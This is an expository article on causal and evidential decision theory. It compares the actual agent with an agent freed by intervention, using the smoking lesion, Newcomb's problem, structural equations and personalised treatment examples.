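# Two causal models of a choice: the actual agent and the agent freed from influences on the decision

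## Why one choice needs two causal models

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among the acts open to it, given its beliefs and values. Causal theories of choice, one branch of the subject, rank acts by what each would bring about. But an act also has causes, such as genes, habits, character and the prior state of the world, and these often influence other things the agent cares about. To separate the effects of an act from the effects of its causes, causal theorists compare two agents. The actual agent is subject to everything that in fact influences its decision. The freed agent is similar, except that its act does not depend on the usual influences. A causal model is a mathematical description of what causes what and with what probability. The actual model describes the actual agent, and the intervened model describes the freed agent.

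### The smoking lesion

The usual introduction to the problem is the smoking lesion, a story about an imaginary world in which a gene disposes people to smoke and also gives many of them lung cancer. Smoking itself is harmless, and the gene explains the entire correlation between smoking and cancer. *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* (Stern 2021) calls the story Big Tobacco's Dream, because cigarette companies once hoped the real world was like this. An agent in that world would enjoy smoking, would hate to get cancer, and does not know whether it carries the gene. The problem is whether it should smoke.

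In the lesion story, "people who smoke get cancer more often" is true and "smoking would give me cancer" is false. This is possible because the two sentences concern different causal systems. The first describes a population in which people smoke or abstain for the usual reasons, including the gene. The second concerns a system in which a person smokes for some reason unconnected with the gene. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, uses a different quantity for each system. To measure an association, one compares the average outcome of people who in fact smoke with that of people who in fact do not. To measure a causal effect, one compares the average outcome if everybody smoked with the average outcome if nobody did. For lung cancer, the association is large and the effect is zero.

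The same contrast appears in research. A researcher who only observes smokers will find more cancer among them, because more of them carry the gene. If the researcher instead flips a coin to decide which volunteers smoke, both groups will contain roughly the same proportion of gene carriers as the general population, and cancer will be about equally common in both. Schwarz describes a case with a negative correlation in *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*. People who take some substance have less of a certain disease, but only because health-conscious people both take the substance and exercise. The apparent benefit would disappear in a controlled trial, because being in the treatment group is not evidence that someone is health-conscious.

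### Graphs, probabilities and interventions

Causal graphs make the contrast exact. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from one variable to another when the first is a direct cause of the second. "Direct" is relative to the variables in the graph: with a further variable for nicotine cravings, the gene might cause smoking only by way of the cravings. The graph of the lesion story has three variables and two arrows:

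smoking ← gene → cancer

The gene is exogenous, meaning no other variable in the model causes it. Smoking and cancer are endogenous, since the gene causes both.

Besides arrows, a causal model has probabilities. The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the share of B-cases that are also A-cases, or P(A and B) divided by P(B). In the lesion world, P(cancer | smoking) is higher than P(cancer | no smoking), although no arrow connects smoking and cancer.

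The causal Markov condition is the axiom that connects the probabilities to the arrows. Under this condition, a variable is probabilistically independent of everything that is not one of its effects, given the values of its direct causes. Stern's example is the correlation between sunscreen sales and ice cream sales, which disappears among days with the same weather. In the lesion world, the gene plays the same role as the weather. Smokers and abstainers get cancer equally often among carriers, and also among non-carriers. Smoking and cancer are correlated overall only because carriers are more common among smokers.

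The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes two attitudes to the axiom. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the theory, treats it as a theorem about deterministic systems, which holds whenever the causes left out of the model are independent of one another. Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines treat it as closer to an empirical hypothesis about well-chosen variables, and point out that anyone who trusts a randomised trial already relies on a special case of it. Some pairs of quantum measurements seem to violate the axiom, but the examples in decision theory are not of that kind.

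An intervention is a cause from outside the model that fixes a variable's value regardless of that variable's usual causes and leaves every other causal relation unchanged. The same encyclopedia entry gives the example of a gas grill. Normally the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how the meat cooks depends on the flame. Someone who pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match sets the flame regardless of the gas level and the igniter. The meat still cooks according to the flame, but the size of the flame no longer indicates the gas level. On the graph, the intervention removes the arrows into the flame and keeps the arrow from the flame to the meat.

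In the lesion graph, the same operation removes the arrow from the gene to smoking. Smoking then has no cause within the model and no effect on cancer, so by the causal Markov condition the two are independent. This operation produces the intervened model, and the coin in the imaginary trial is an intervention in this sense. Pearl writes P(cancer | do(smoking)) for the probability of cancer in the intervened model. The encyclopedia warns that this notation is misleading because it looks like an ordinary conditional probability, but do(smoking) is not an event in the original probability space.

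### Two rules for choosing

The two main decision theories both average the value of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by probability, but they use different probabilities. Here u(a, s) is the value of doing act a when the world is in state s.

Evidential decision theory is the rule to choose the act that, taken as news, makes good outcomes most likely. In the form that Richard Jeffrey gave it, the agent maximises

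V(a) = Σ P(s | a) · u(a, s),

where the sum runs over the possible states.

Causal decision theory is the rule to choose the act whose effects are best in expectation. In the language of causal graphs the agent maximises

U(a) = Σ P(s | do(a)) · u(a, s).

Causal decision theory is older than this formulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1972 to use the probability that the state would obtain if the agent performed the act. David Lewis later used an average over hypotheses about how the things the agent cares about depend on its acts, weighting each hypothesis by a probability that is not conditional on the act. The two versions usually agree.

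The two rules also agree about everyday choices. In the encyclopedia's example, a student decides not to study because he reasons that the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. His mistake is ignoring that studying raises the probability of passing. Studying is evidence that he will pass because it helps cause him to pass, so either rule corrects the mistake.

Evidential and causal decision theory disagree in the lesion story. Smoking is evidence that the agent has the gene, so an evidential decision theorist who fears cancer enough abstains. A causal decision theorist smokes, because the probability of cancer is the same under do(smoking) and do(abstaining), and smoking is more pleasant. Stern states explicitly that the evidential verdict requires the correlation to hold given everything the agent already knows. If the gene influenced smoking only through a craving that the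 agent could feel, the craving would already be evidence of the gene, and smoking would add none.

### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published the best-known case of disagreement in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor examined the agent and predicted the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. The agent knows all this, and knows that the predictor is right 99% of the time.

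| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A predictor can be right 99% of the time without any skill. If 99 people in 100 take both boxes, a predictor who always says "both" achieves this. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) therefore states the accuracy separately for those who take one box and those who take two, and adds that nothing the agent knows about itself should change that accuracy. Neal also has the predictor fill the boxes before the agent begins its final deliberation, so that no thought during that deliberation can influence their contents.

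If the predictor is 99% accurate for both groups, one-boxing has an evidential expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Two-boxing has 0.99 × $1,000 plus 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000. Evidential decision theory therefore favours one-boxing. With these sums it would do so for any accuracy above 50.05%, so the puzzle does not require a near-infallible predictor.

In the causal graph, some earlier state of the agent, such as its character or the condition of its brain, causes both the choice and the prediction, and the prediction determines what is in the box. Let q be the probability that the box contains the million. No arrow runs from the choice to the prediction, so intervening on the choice doesn't change q. One-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. Causal decision theory therefore favours taking both boxes whatever q is.

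Fifty-seven years of argument have not settled which verdict is right. One-boxers point to the results: on average they get $990,000, while two-boxers get $11,000. Causal theorists usually reply that the predictor rewards an irrational choice, and that each one-boxer would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Stern sympathises with the causal side but finds this reply unsatisfying, and argues in *Correlation, Causation, and Choice* (2026) that causal theorists must explain why an agent should ever turn down the option it expects to leave it better off.

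### What each model contributes

Causal decision theory needs the actual model to find the probability that the box is full, and the intervened model to find the expected value of each act. Suppose that 70% of the people who face Newcomb's problem take one box. In the actual model, the predictor fills the box for 99% of that 70% and, by mistake, for 1% of the other 30%, which makes 69.6% of all cases. An agent with no special information about itself should therefore set q at 0.696. In the actual model, each act is also evidence about the box, which contains the million in 99% of one-boxing cases and 1% of two-boxing cases. In the intervened model, the probability that the box is full stays at 0.696 whichever act the agent chooses, so the expected values are $696,000 for taking one box and $697,000 for taking both.

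An agent with only the actual model could not tell evidence from influence. For example, an official in the lesion world who took P(cancer | smoking) as a measure of smoking's effect would ban cigarettes to lower the cancer rate, but the rate would not fall.

The intervened model has different problems when used alone. Its probabilities have to come from data on actual agents, because the frequency of the gene, or of a prediction of one-boxing, is a fact about a population of people who act for the usual reasons. It also gives bad forecasts of those agents. If a bystander sees somebody take only the opaque box and can bet on its contents before it is opened, the right probability for the million is 99%, but the intervened model gives 69.6%. An insurer in the lesion world who ignored smoking when setting premiums would lose money for the same reason. Finally, the intervened model leaves out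 the predictor's skill, without which there is no Newcomb's problem. If a fair coin picked the act, the predictor would be right half the time, however good its record with people who choose for themselves.

Causal decision theorists could therefore keep the evidential formula and change the model they put into it. Glymour and Meek argued in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994) that much of the disagreement between the two camps arises because evidential theorists condition on the act, while causal theorists condition on an intervention that brings it about. Hitchcock extended this proposal to cases with crystal balls and time travellers in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (2015). If the proposal is right, both theories would give the same advice to an agent certain that its own decision was an intervention. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent is ever entitled to that certainty.

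### What the comparison leaves open

It is hard to say what the agent is like once the arrow into its choice has been erased. The freed smoker has the same chance of carrying the gene as anybody else, since the intervention does not change the gene. But the gene influences smoking through cravings, tastes and reasoning, which the three-variable graph leaves out. If the freed agent keeps its craving and abstains, it acts against its own inclination. If the craving changes along with the act, the actual and freed agents differ in more than the act.

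Theorists also have to explain how the freed agent comes to act otherwise. In a randomized trial, a coin toss determines the choice. An agent deciding alone has no coin, so theorists have proposed an independent causal process, as James Woodward does, or what Lewis called a minor "miracle". Schwarz objects that earlier causes may completely determine even a real choice, leaving no room for an outside cause.

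In Newcomb's problem, the predictor examined the actual agent. The intervened model holds the resulting prediction fixed whatever the freed agent chooses, but not everyone accepts that it should. Sjölander draws an arrow to the prediction from the decision theory that the agent follows, because the predictor may pick up signs of that theory in the agent's body language or neural activity. Changing the theory could then alter the prediction, even though changing the act alone could not. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) uses different graphs for Newcomb's problem and the cancer case, because cancer does not depend on the output of the agent's decision procedure. Neal holds that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the agent's thoughts. On some views of consciousness, the simulation would itself be a conscious agent, and the agent deliberating could not tell whether it was the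 original or the copy. Neal concludes that in this special case even causal decision theory favours taking one box.

Finally, the actual agent needs a reason to follow the advice. Stern observes in *The Chances of Choices* that an agent who sees itself as intervening in Newcomb's problem must see the predictor as unable to predict its choice, but an agent who knows the predictor's record has no reason to think itself an exception. A defender of two-boxing can answer that the norms of rational choice apply only to genuine choices, that genuine choices are interventions, and that the agent should therefore choose "only for your intervening self". The agent then follows advice meant for the freed agent while being fairly sure that it is not that agent. One-boxers can accept every number in the intervened model and still ask why the actual agent, who will open the actual box, should take the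 advice.

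## Building the freed agent's model from the actual agent's

Erasing the arrow from the gene to smoking removes one cause of the freed agent's act. To compare smoking with abstaining, a decision maker also needs the freed agent's chance of cancer under each option. Causal modellers derive these chances from data on actual agents in three ways: they drop a factor from a product of probabilities, add a switch to the graph, or replace an equation.

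### The lesion with numbers

Suppose 20% of the people in the lesion world carry the gene. Carriers smoke with probability 0.8 and non-carriers with probability 0.2. Cancer develops in 50% of carriers and 5% of non-carriers, whether or not they smoke. An agent values smoking at +10 and cancer at −100.

Conditioning on smoking means looking only at smokers. Carriers who smoke make up 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of the population, and non-carriers who smoke make up 0.8 × 0.2 = 16%. Half of smokers therefore carry the gene, and a smoker's probability of cancer is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.275. Among the 68% who abstain, one in seventeen carries the gene, and the probability of cancer is about 0.076. Under evidential decision theory, smoking is worth 10 − 27.5 = −17.5 and abstaining is worth about −7.6, so abstaining is the better choice.

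### Three constructions, one answer

Under the causal Markov condition, the probability of any complete combination of values is a product with one factor for each variable. Each factor is the probability of the variable's value given its direct causes:

P(gene, smoking, cancer) = P(gene) × P(smoking | gene) × P(cancer | gene).

Intervening on smoking replaces the middle factor with 1 for the chosen act and 0 for the alternative, and leaves the other factors unchanged. The table shows the four kinds of smoker under both operations.

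| | Share of the actual population | After conditioning on smoking | After intervening to smoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier, cancer | 0.080 | 0.250 | 0.100 |
| Carrier, no cancer | 0.080 | 0.250 | 0.100 |
| Non-carrier, cancer | 0.008 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| Non-carrier, no cancer | 0.152 | 0.475 | 0.760 |

Conditioning divides every share by 0.32, the proportion of people who smoke, while intervening divides each share by the probability that a person of that kind smokes, which is 0.8 for carriers and 0.2 for non-carriers. Non-carriers make up half of smokers but 80% of the population, and intervening restores their weight to 80%. The probability of cancer is then 0.14, the same as after an intervention to abstain. Smoking is therefore worth 10 − 14 = −4 and abstaining is worth −14, a difference equal to the pleasure of smoking.

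Adding a switch gives the same result without removing anything from the graph. Heckerman and Shachter (1995), in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, describe this device, which they take from Pearl. Smoking gets a further direct cause with the values "idle", "set to smoke" and "set to abstain":

intervention → smoking ← gene → cancer

When the switch is idle, carriers smoke with probability 0.8 and non-carriers with probability 0.2, as before. When it is at "set to smoke", everybody smokes, whatever their genes. A single graph now contains both the actual and the intervened models. The position of the switch is independent of the gene, so a person whose switch is at "set to smoke" has a 20% chance of being a carrier and a 14% chance of cancer.

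The switch doesn't need a probability of its own. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) treats it only as a label for the regime, observational or interventional, under which the data arise, and stresses that an analyst has to justify whatever links the two regimes. In the lesion graph, the link is that the cancer rate among carriers is the same at every setting of the switch, and so is the rate among non-carriers.

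Replacing an equation requires a more detailed model, in which each endogenous variable is a function of its direct causes and an error term, which stands for everything else that affects the variable. In the lesion example, the error terms can be two random numbers between 0 and 1 for each person, a smoking number and a cancer number. A carrier smokes if the smoking number is below 0.8, and a non-carrier smokes if it is below 0.2. A carrier gets cancer if the cancer number is below 0.5, and a non-carrier if it is below 0.05. These rules reproduce all the probabilities above. An intervention replaces the rule for smoking with "smoking = yes". The rule for cancer does not depend on smoking, so the probability of cancer is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05, which is again 0.14.

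The results match because the deleted rule and the smoking number together generated only the factor P(smoking | gene), so deleting the rule and dropping the factor are the same change. The switch just combines the old rule and the new one into a longer rule.

The match depends on the two random numbers being independent. If stress caused both smoking and cancer, smokers would get more cancer than abstainers with the same genes, and the product of three factors would no longer fit the actual frequencies. An analyst who added an arrow from smoking to cancer to restore the fit would get the effect of smoking wrong. Sjölander recommends including every common cause as a variable, after which it is reasonable to treat the remaining error terms as independent.

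### What "otherwise similar" means

The equations also define exactly how the freed agent is otherwise similar to the actual one. For Sjölander, an agent is a particular setting of the error terms, which in the lesion model are gene status, smoking number and cancer number. The freed agent has the same background factors as the actual agent and obeys the same remaining equations.

A carrier whose smoking number is 0.5 and whose cancer number is 0.3 smokes and gets cancer. If an intervention makes her abstain, she still gets cancer, because she still carries the gene and her cancer number is still 0.3. A non-carrier with the same two numbers abstains and stays healthy, and he would also stay healthy if an intervention made him smoke. Both keep their smoking numbers under intervention, along with whatever habits or tastes those numbers stand for, but these no longer influence whether they smoke.

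The freed agent must be similar to the actual agent only in what the act does not affect. If smoking caused a cough, the freed smoker would cough, and that would not violate the similarity.

Huber's *Intervening is Conditioning* describes the same construction in terms of possible worlds. Each setting of the exogenous variables determines one world in the actual model and one in the intervened model. An intervention moves all of the setting's probability from the first world to the second, an operation Lewis called imaging. The freed population therefore has the same mixture of backgrounds as the actual one. Conditioning instead discards every world in which the act does not occur and scales up the probabilities of the rest, which in the lesion case raises the share of carriers from 20% to 50%.

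### Changing one mechanism and leaving the others alone

All three constructions assume that one can replace the mechanism behind an act without changing any other mechanism. This assumption is usually called modularity, or the independence of mechanisms. *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024) quotes Pearl's version: "external changes affecting one equation do not imply changes to the others". *Causality in the human niche* (2025) gives the example that turning on a garden hose wets the ground but does not change how rain wets it. Without such an assumption, one could not use cancer rates among actual carriers to infer the rate among freed ones.

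The assumption is doubtful in several kinds of cases, including those where two variables cannot change separately. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) gives the example of an object's colour and its particular shade, since nobody can change the colour and keep the shade. A lesion graph with one variable for smoking and another for the number of cigarettes smoked would have the same problem.

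Other mechanisms adapt. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) gives the example of an immune system that modifies its own response to a virus over time, so that an equation that once described the response no longer does.

The problem is often the method of intervening. Heckerman and Shachter imagine giving someone a large sum of stolen money, and telling them it is stolen, to learn how wealth affects happiness. This is an intervention on wealth for someone who does not care where money comes from, but not for most people, because knowing the money is stolen affects their happiness directly. So we need to know something about the causes of happiness before we can tell whether the gift is an intervention. Heckerman and Shachter conclude that causal claims are relative to the decisions available. For example, a person's sex may be a cause of breast cancer relative to genetic surgery at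 conception, but not relative to an operation at birth.

The lesion story could fail in the same way. Suppose that overriding a carrier's disposition to smoke were stressful, and that the stress raised the risk of cancer. Carriers made to abstain would then get cancer more than half the time. The figure of 0.14 would be wrong for abstaining, even though every frequency in the actual population was right.

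### Doing what one would have done anyway

Consistency is the principle that making an agent do what it would have done anyway doesn't change its outcomes. For example, an intervention that makes a smoker smoke should change nothing. Structural models satisfy this principle by construction. If the usual equation for smoking already yields "smoking = yes", replacing it with "smoking = yes" leaves the inputs to every other equation unchanged.

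Consistency explains how the figures of 0.275 and 0.14 fit together. When everybody has to smoke, the 32% who would have smoked anyway get cancer at their usual rate of 27.5%. The other 68% would have abstained, and since smoking is harmless, they keep their usual rate of about 7.6%. The weighted average is 14%. The rate is lower among freed smokers than among actual smokers because only the freed group includes people who would otherwise have abstained.

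Real experiments can violate consistency. In *Personalized Decision Making*, Mueller and Pearl (2022) assume that a patient who chooses a drug would have had the same outcome if a trial had assigned it. They concede that clinicians seldom trust this assumption, because taking part in a trial creates fears and expectations that affect how patients respond. Pearl regards consistency as a theorem about structural models and blames violations on flaws in the experiment, whereas the statistician Donald Rubin treated it as an assumption. In practice, violations matter for an agent's choice if the agent cares how the act comes about. Someone who enjoys a cigarette less when forced to smoke, for example, needs a model in which utility depends on the compulsion as well as on the smoking.

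### Average utility and the agent's own

The value of −4 for smoking is an average. Each smoker gets either 10 or, if they develop cancer, −90. Sjölander therefore distinguishes E(U(a)), the average utility if everybody in the population performed act a, from U(a, ε), the utility that one particular agent with background factors ε would get from a. He defines causal decision theory as maximising the average. He proposes an alternative, personal decision theory, in which each agent should maximise its own counterfactual utility, using its model of itself to predict that utility.

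With these numbers, the two rules agree in the lesion story, because smoking adds exactly 10 for every agent, carrier or not, and so is best both on average and for each individual. The rules differ when an act helps some agents and hurts others. Suppose that smoking gives 60% of agents a utility of 1 and abstaining gives them 0, while for the other 40% the values are reversed. Average utility is then 0.6 if everybody smokes, 0.4 if everybody abstains, and 1 if each agent does what is best for itself.

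Sjölander generalises the example. He scores a decision theory by the average utility that would result if a policymaker got the whole population to follow it. He assumes that each agent's model is correct about whatever its theory requires it to know, and that a theory affects utility only through the acts it prescribes. Under these assumptions, he proves that causal decision theory does at least as well as any theory that prescribes the same act to everybody, which includes evidential decision theory here. He also proves that personal decision theory does at least as well as any other theory, because each agent who follows it gets the best result available to them. The second assumption can fail. A theory might make its followers unhappily introspective, and in Sjölander's own model of Newcomb's problem the agent's theory can influence the prediction.

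The assumption of correct models gives followers of causal decision theory a correct population average, and it gives followers of personal decision theory the correct outcome of both options for themselves. The difference between 0.6 and 1 is therefore largely due to this difference in knowledge. A causal decision theorist who knew which group it belonged to could average over that group alone and would also get 1. Sjölander suspects that some authors already understand causal decision theory in this individual sense, although he has found no clear statement of it.

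Suppose each agent has partial self-knowledge in the form of a hunch about which group it belongs to, and hunches are equally reliable in both groups. If every agent follows its hunch, average utility equals the probability that a hunch is right. Hunches that are right 80% of the time yield 0.8, but hunches that are right 55% of the time yield 0.55, which is worse than having everybody smoke. An agent that weighs its hunch properly against the 60% base rate will ignore any hunch that is less than 60% reliable. It then chooses what is best on average for agents with the same evidence, which is also what causal decision theory recommends when applied to that narrower group.

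### Can agents know their own counterfactuals?

An agent can observe the outcome of only one of its options. Dawid (2014), in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, considers someone deciding whether to take aspirin for a headache. To define the effect of aspirin on this particular headache, a structural model has to assume that the error term would have had the same value whichever decision the person made. Many such models fit the same data but imply different effects for individuals, because they differ in how strongly a person's outcome with aspirin correlates with that person's outcome without it. No data can reveal that correlation. Dawid's approach needs only the distribution of outcomes under each option, which is enough to choose between the options.

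Mueller and Pearl show that data on patients who choose for themselves can sometimes reveal what a trial cannot. Suppose that in a trial 10% of patients die with the drug and 10% die without it. The drug may do nothing to anybody, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%, and the trial cannot distinguish these possibilities. But if every patient who chooses freely survives, the drug must make a difference to some people, who somehow avoid whichever option would kill them.

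In their main example, also invented, 49% of men survive a disease when assigned the drug in a trial, and 21% survive when not assigned it. Of the men who decide for themselves, 70% survive. Since only 21% of men would survive without the drug, at least 49% survive under their own choice but would have died without it. By consistency, these men took the drug, and it saved them. Only 49% of men survive with the drug, so all of them would have died without it, and the drug would kill the 21% who survive without it. Women have almost identical trial results and choose the drug at the same rate, but only 27% of the women who choose it survive, compared with 70% of the men who do. The same kind of reasoning shows that the drug saves 28% of women and kills none.

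Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call the use of such figures for treatment decisions "dangerously misguided". A doctor who cannot tell which men the drug would kill saves the most lives by treating all of them, because 49 in 100 survive with the drug and 21 without it. If the doctor withheld the drug to avoid harming anyone, 28 more men in every 100 would die. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) also warns that, where the outcome is death, policies chosen by counterfactual reasoning will generally let more people die. Dawid and Senn accept that individual effects would be the right guide if someone could perfectly predict a patient's outcome both with and without treatment, but they regard such cases as highly atypical.

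Their objection is sound for the doctor, but the counterfactual figures show the value of better information. If doctors found a marker for the men the drug would kill, 70% of men could survive. Men who choose for themselves already survive at this rate, so in the example their choices carry the information the doctor lacks. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) argues that this information accounts for the whole dispute. Under Mueller and Pearl's minimal assumptions, a counterfactual analysis and an analysis based on hypothetical experiments always agree about harm if both use the non-experimental data.

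Likewise, personal decision theory is the best rule for agents who know how each option would turn out for them. For everyone else, it becomes a rule about averages over similar agents, and the practical gains come from learning more about oneself.

### When is a choice an intervention?

So far the freed agent's probabilities have come from a mathematical operation, but a decision maker also needs some reason to think that its own act corresponds to that operation. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, show how easily the reasoning for this correspondence becomes circular. Suppose a forecaster predicts that making people smoke will leave the cancer rate at 14%. Experimenters hand out cigarettes, and the rate rises to 20%. The forecaster can reply that the experimenters must have changed something besides smoking. If the forecaster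 counts an experiment as an intervention on smoking only when the cancer rate stays at 14%, no experiment can refute the model.

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that any rule for matching actions to interventions is circular in this way if it meets a certain set of attractive requirements. They suggest that scientists avoid the circularity in practice by using experimental protocols, background knowledge and convention to restrict which procedures count.

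Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025), in *Decision making, symmetry and structure*, look for assumptions that would justify the match for a decision maker who has only records of other people's behaviour. In their example, a writer wants to know whether a romance or a science fiction novel would sell better, and has data on the genre and sales of many books and on their authors' earlier sales. Among authors with sales records like the writer's, romance sells better. But the writer may have no talent for romance, or could produce an obvious science fiction novel designed to trick the bookseller's algorithm into filing it under romance. In both cases the book's genre is "romance", but nothing in the data guarantees the usual sales.

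One sufficient assumption is that sales respond to genre and past record in the same way in every case, including the writer's future books, whatever the writer does. Johnston and colleagues show that this assumption is too strong, because it implies that a writer with enough data on strangers' books would learn nothing more from the sales of 999 books of their own. Few people would accept that, since the writer's own books sold under conditions much closer to those of the next book.

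They replace it with a weaker assumption, which they call precedent. Under this assumption, whatever the decision maker can do, in whatever circumstances, somebody has done before, and the result is in the data. The decision maker does not need to know which records these are. Precedent justifies treating an act as an intervention when combined with a form of the independence of mechanisms and a particular pattern in the data, but not on its own.

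Their illustration concerns body weight and mortality. People in the data consulted a dietician, a sports coach, a general practitioner, a surgeon or nobody. These groups presumably had different methods and reasons for controlling their weight. If the methods affected mortality other than through weight, people of the same weight should die at different rates in different groups. If they die at the same rate, it seems that only the weight they reached matters. Someone choosing among methods already used by people in the data could then treat the choice as an intervention on weight.

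The inference would fail if differences between the groups exactly hid the effects of their methods. For instance, surgery might be worse for health than dieting, but the surgery patients might have started out healthier by just enough to cancel the difference. The independence of mechanisms rules out such coincidences.

Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem requires an exact independence, while real data can show only an approximate one. The theorem also requires assumptions about unobserved causes, because a hidden influence on sales might be unrelated to genre in past data but become related to it as soon as the writer acts on a plan. They propose testing the principle by checking whether relationships that pass their test in observational data also hold in experiments.

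The lesion world fails the test, as it should. Among smokers, those with a carrier parent would get more cancer than those without, because they are more likely to carry the gene. So the theorem does not justify treating the smokers' cancer rate of 27.5% as the consequence of smoking. To use the theorem, the agent would probably need data on the gene itself, and could then check whether the gene and smoking together account for all the differences in cancer.

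### Intervening as a kind of conditioning

If an agent may regard its act as an intervention, it has more evidence than the bare fact that the act occurs. Huber argues from this that the probabilities after an intervention are themselves conditional probabilities. In the lesion story, the two calculations differ in a single term:

P(cancer | smoking) = Σ P(cancer | smoking, gene) · P(gene | smoking) = 0.275

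P(cancer | do(smoking)) = Σ P(cancer | smoking, gene) · P(gene) = 0.14

Both sums run over having and lacking the gene. The upper formula revises the probability of the gene from 0.2 to 0.5, as someone should who learns only that a person smokes. But learning that an intervention made the person smoke includes learning that the background is unchanged. Huber therefore conditions on the act together with each possible background, then averages using the backgrounds' original probabilities. He appeals to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle of using one's total evidence. Causal decision theory then becomes a kind of evidential decision theory, much as in Glymour and Meek's proposal.

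The averaging step makes the calculation causal, because there the agent does not treat smoking as evidence about the gene. The agent has a single event to condition on only if the model has a switch, and that event is the switch being at "set to smoke". *Qualitative Mechanism Independence* (2025) contains a theorem to this effect, which says that conditioning on a suitably defined "do" event reproduces the intervention as long as the random influences on the mechanisms are independent of one another and of the other exogenous variables.

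Huber also makes the bolder claim that one can calculate the effects of interventions by conditioning on all the exogenous variables, without specifying a causal model beyond saying which variables are exogenous. But a complete background fixes what the actual agent does. A non-carrier with a smoking number of 0.5 is certain to abstain, so smoking has probability zero given that background, and the probability of cancer given both, defined as a ratio, is undefined. Huber acknowledges this difficulty in a related calculation and notes that one can always consult the causal model when it arises. It arises for every agent whose freed counterpart acts differently, which for smoking is 68% of the population, so for these agents the calculation still depends on the model's equations.

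Huber's argument is more secure when the background consists only of the gene, since some non-carriers do smoke. Even then, it helps only an agent who has evidence that she brings about the act all by herself. Huber says that a decision maker's total evidence often includes this information. An agent without it would have to condition on the act alone, and in the lesion story she would again get −17.5 for smoking and −7.6 for abstaining.

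## Whether a real decision is free of prior influences

Huber treats the probabilities after an intervention as conditional probabilities. An agent who conditions on intervening when it chooses seems to need some reason to think that its decision is an intervention. In their 1994 proposal, which centres on this condition, Glymour and Meek suggested that evidential and causal decision theorists follow the same rule but disagree about whether a decision is a kind of intervention.

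### One rule, two events

The shared rule is Jeffrey's formula, which conditions on the agent's option without specifying which event counts as taking that option. In Newcomb's problem, the event could be that the agent takes both boxes or that the agent intervenes to take both boxes.

With the intervention added, the graph around the choice is:

prediction ← earlier state → choice ← intervention

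The earlier state and the intervention are separate causes of the choice, and the graph contains no other connection between them, so they are independent by the causal Markov condition. Learning that someone intervened to take both boxes therefore gives no evidence about that person's earlier state or about the prediction. Learning only that the person took both boxes does give evidence, because the earlier state is usually what causes people to take both.

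Jeffrey's formula therefore favours one box if the agent conditions on the act alone, and both boxes if it conditions on the intervention.

Glymour and Meek advised working out whether the act is an intervention in the situation at hand and conditioning accordingly, without claiming that one of these events is always the right one. Pearl went further, appealing to common sense for the view that agents should see themselves as intervening in every genuine decision (reported in Stern, 2016, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*).

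According to Stern, an agent who takes this view of itself has to believe that some causes of its act lie outside the model, and that the intention it forms by deliberating is one of them. Everyday choices often meet both conditions. In Stern's example, a girl named Moriah wants to dye her skin yellowish for a zombie costume. Iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue, so people with yellowish skin are tired more often. But her wish to look like a zombie has nothing to do with her iron level, so she would be wrong to avoid the dye for fear of fatigue. Conditioning on the act would lead her to make that mistake, while conditioning on an intervention would not.

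If deciding means setting a switch, the agent can also leave the switch alone, an option that the usual lists of acts omit. A habitual smoker on her way to a bar can decide to smoke, decide to abstain, or make no decision and act from habit, in which case she remains the actual agent. Stern welcomes this third option. It explains how the smoker can think there is a 45% chance that she will smoke tonight and still have something to decide, since 45% is her chance of smoking if she makes no decision.

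### The predictor's record

Newcomb's problem is harder than Moriah's because the predictor's record covers people who deliberated about the same choice. The record also limits how many of them can have intervened. Suppose the predictor is right about half of the interveners, as it would be if it could only guess. With a 99% record, at most 2 in every 100 choosers can then have intervened, and that many only if the predictor made no mistakes about anyone else. An agent with no special information about itself should therefore be at least 98% confident that it is not intervening.

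A two-boxer may think the norms of choice apply only to genuine choices, meaning interventions. That two-boxer can accept this figure and advise the agent to plan for the remaining 2%.

For an interventionist, the requirement that a choice be genuine supports taking both boxes, but Jeffrey took it to mean that decision theory need not provide advice for a Newcomb chooser. He had once said that Newcomb's problem might be seen as a rock on which Bayesianism must founder. According to the philosopher and cognitive scientist Peter Slezak, in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion* (2005), by 2004 Jeffrey no longer regarded it as a genuine decision problem, and compared such problems to Escher's drawing of an impossible staircase. Jeffrey argued that the choosers have too much evidence about how their acts correlate with the state of the world to see themselves as choosing freely. Slezak also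 doubts that a Newcomb chooser makes a genuine choice.

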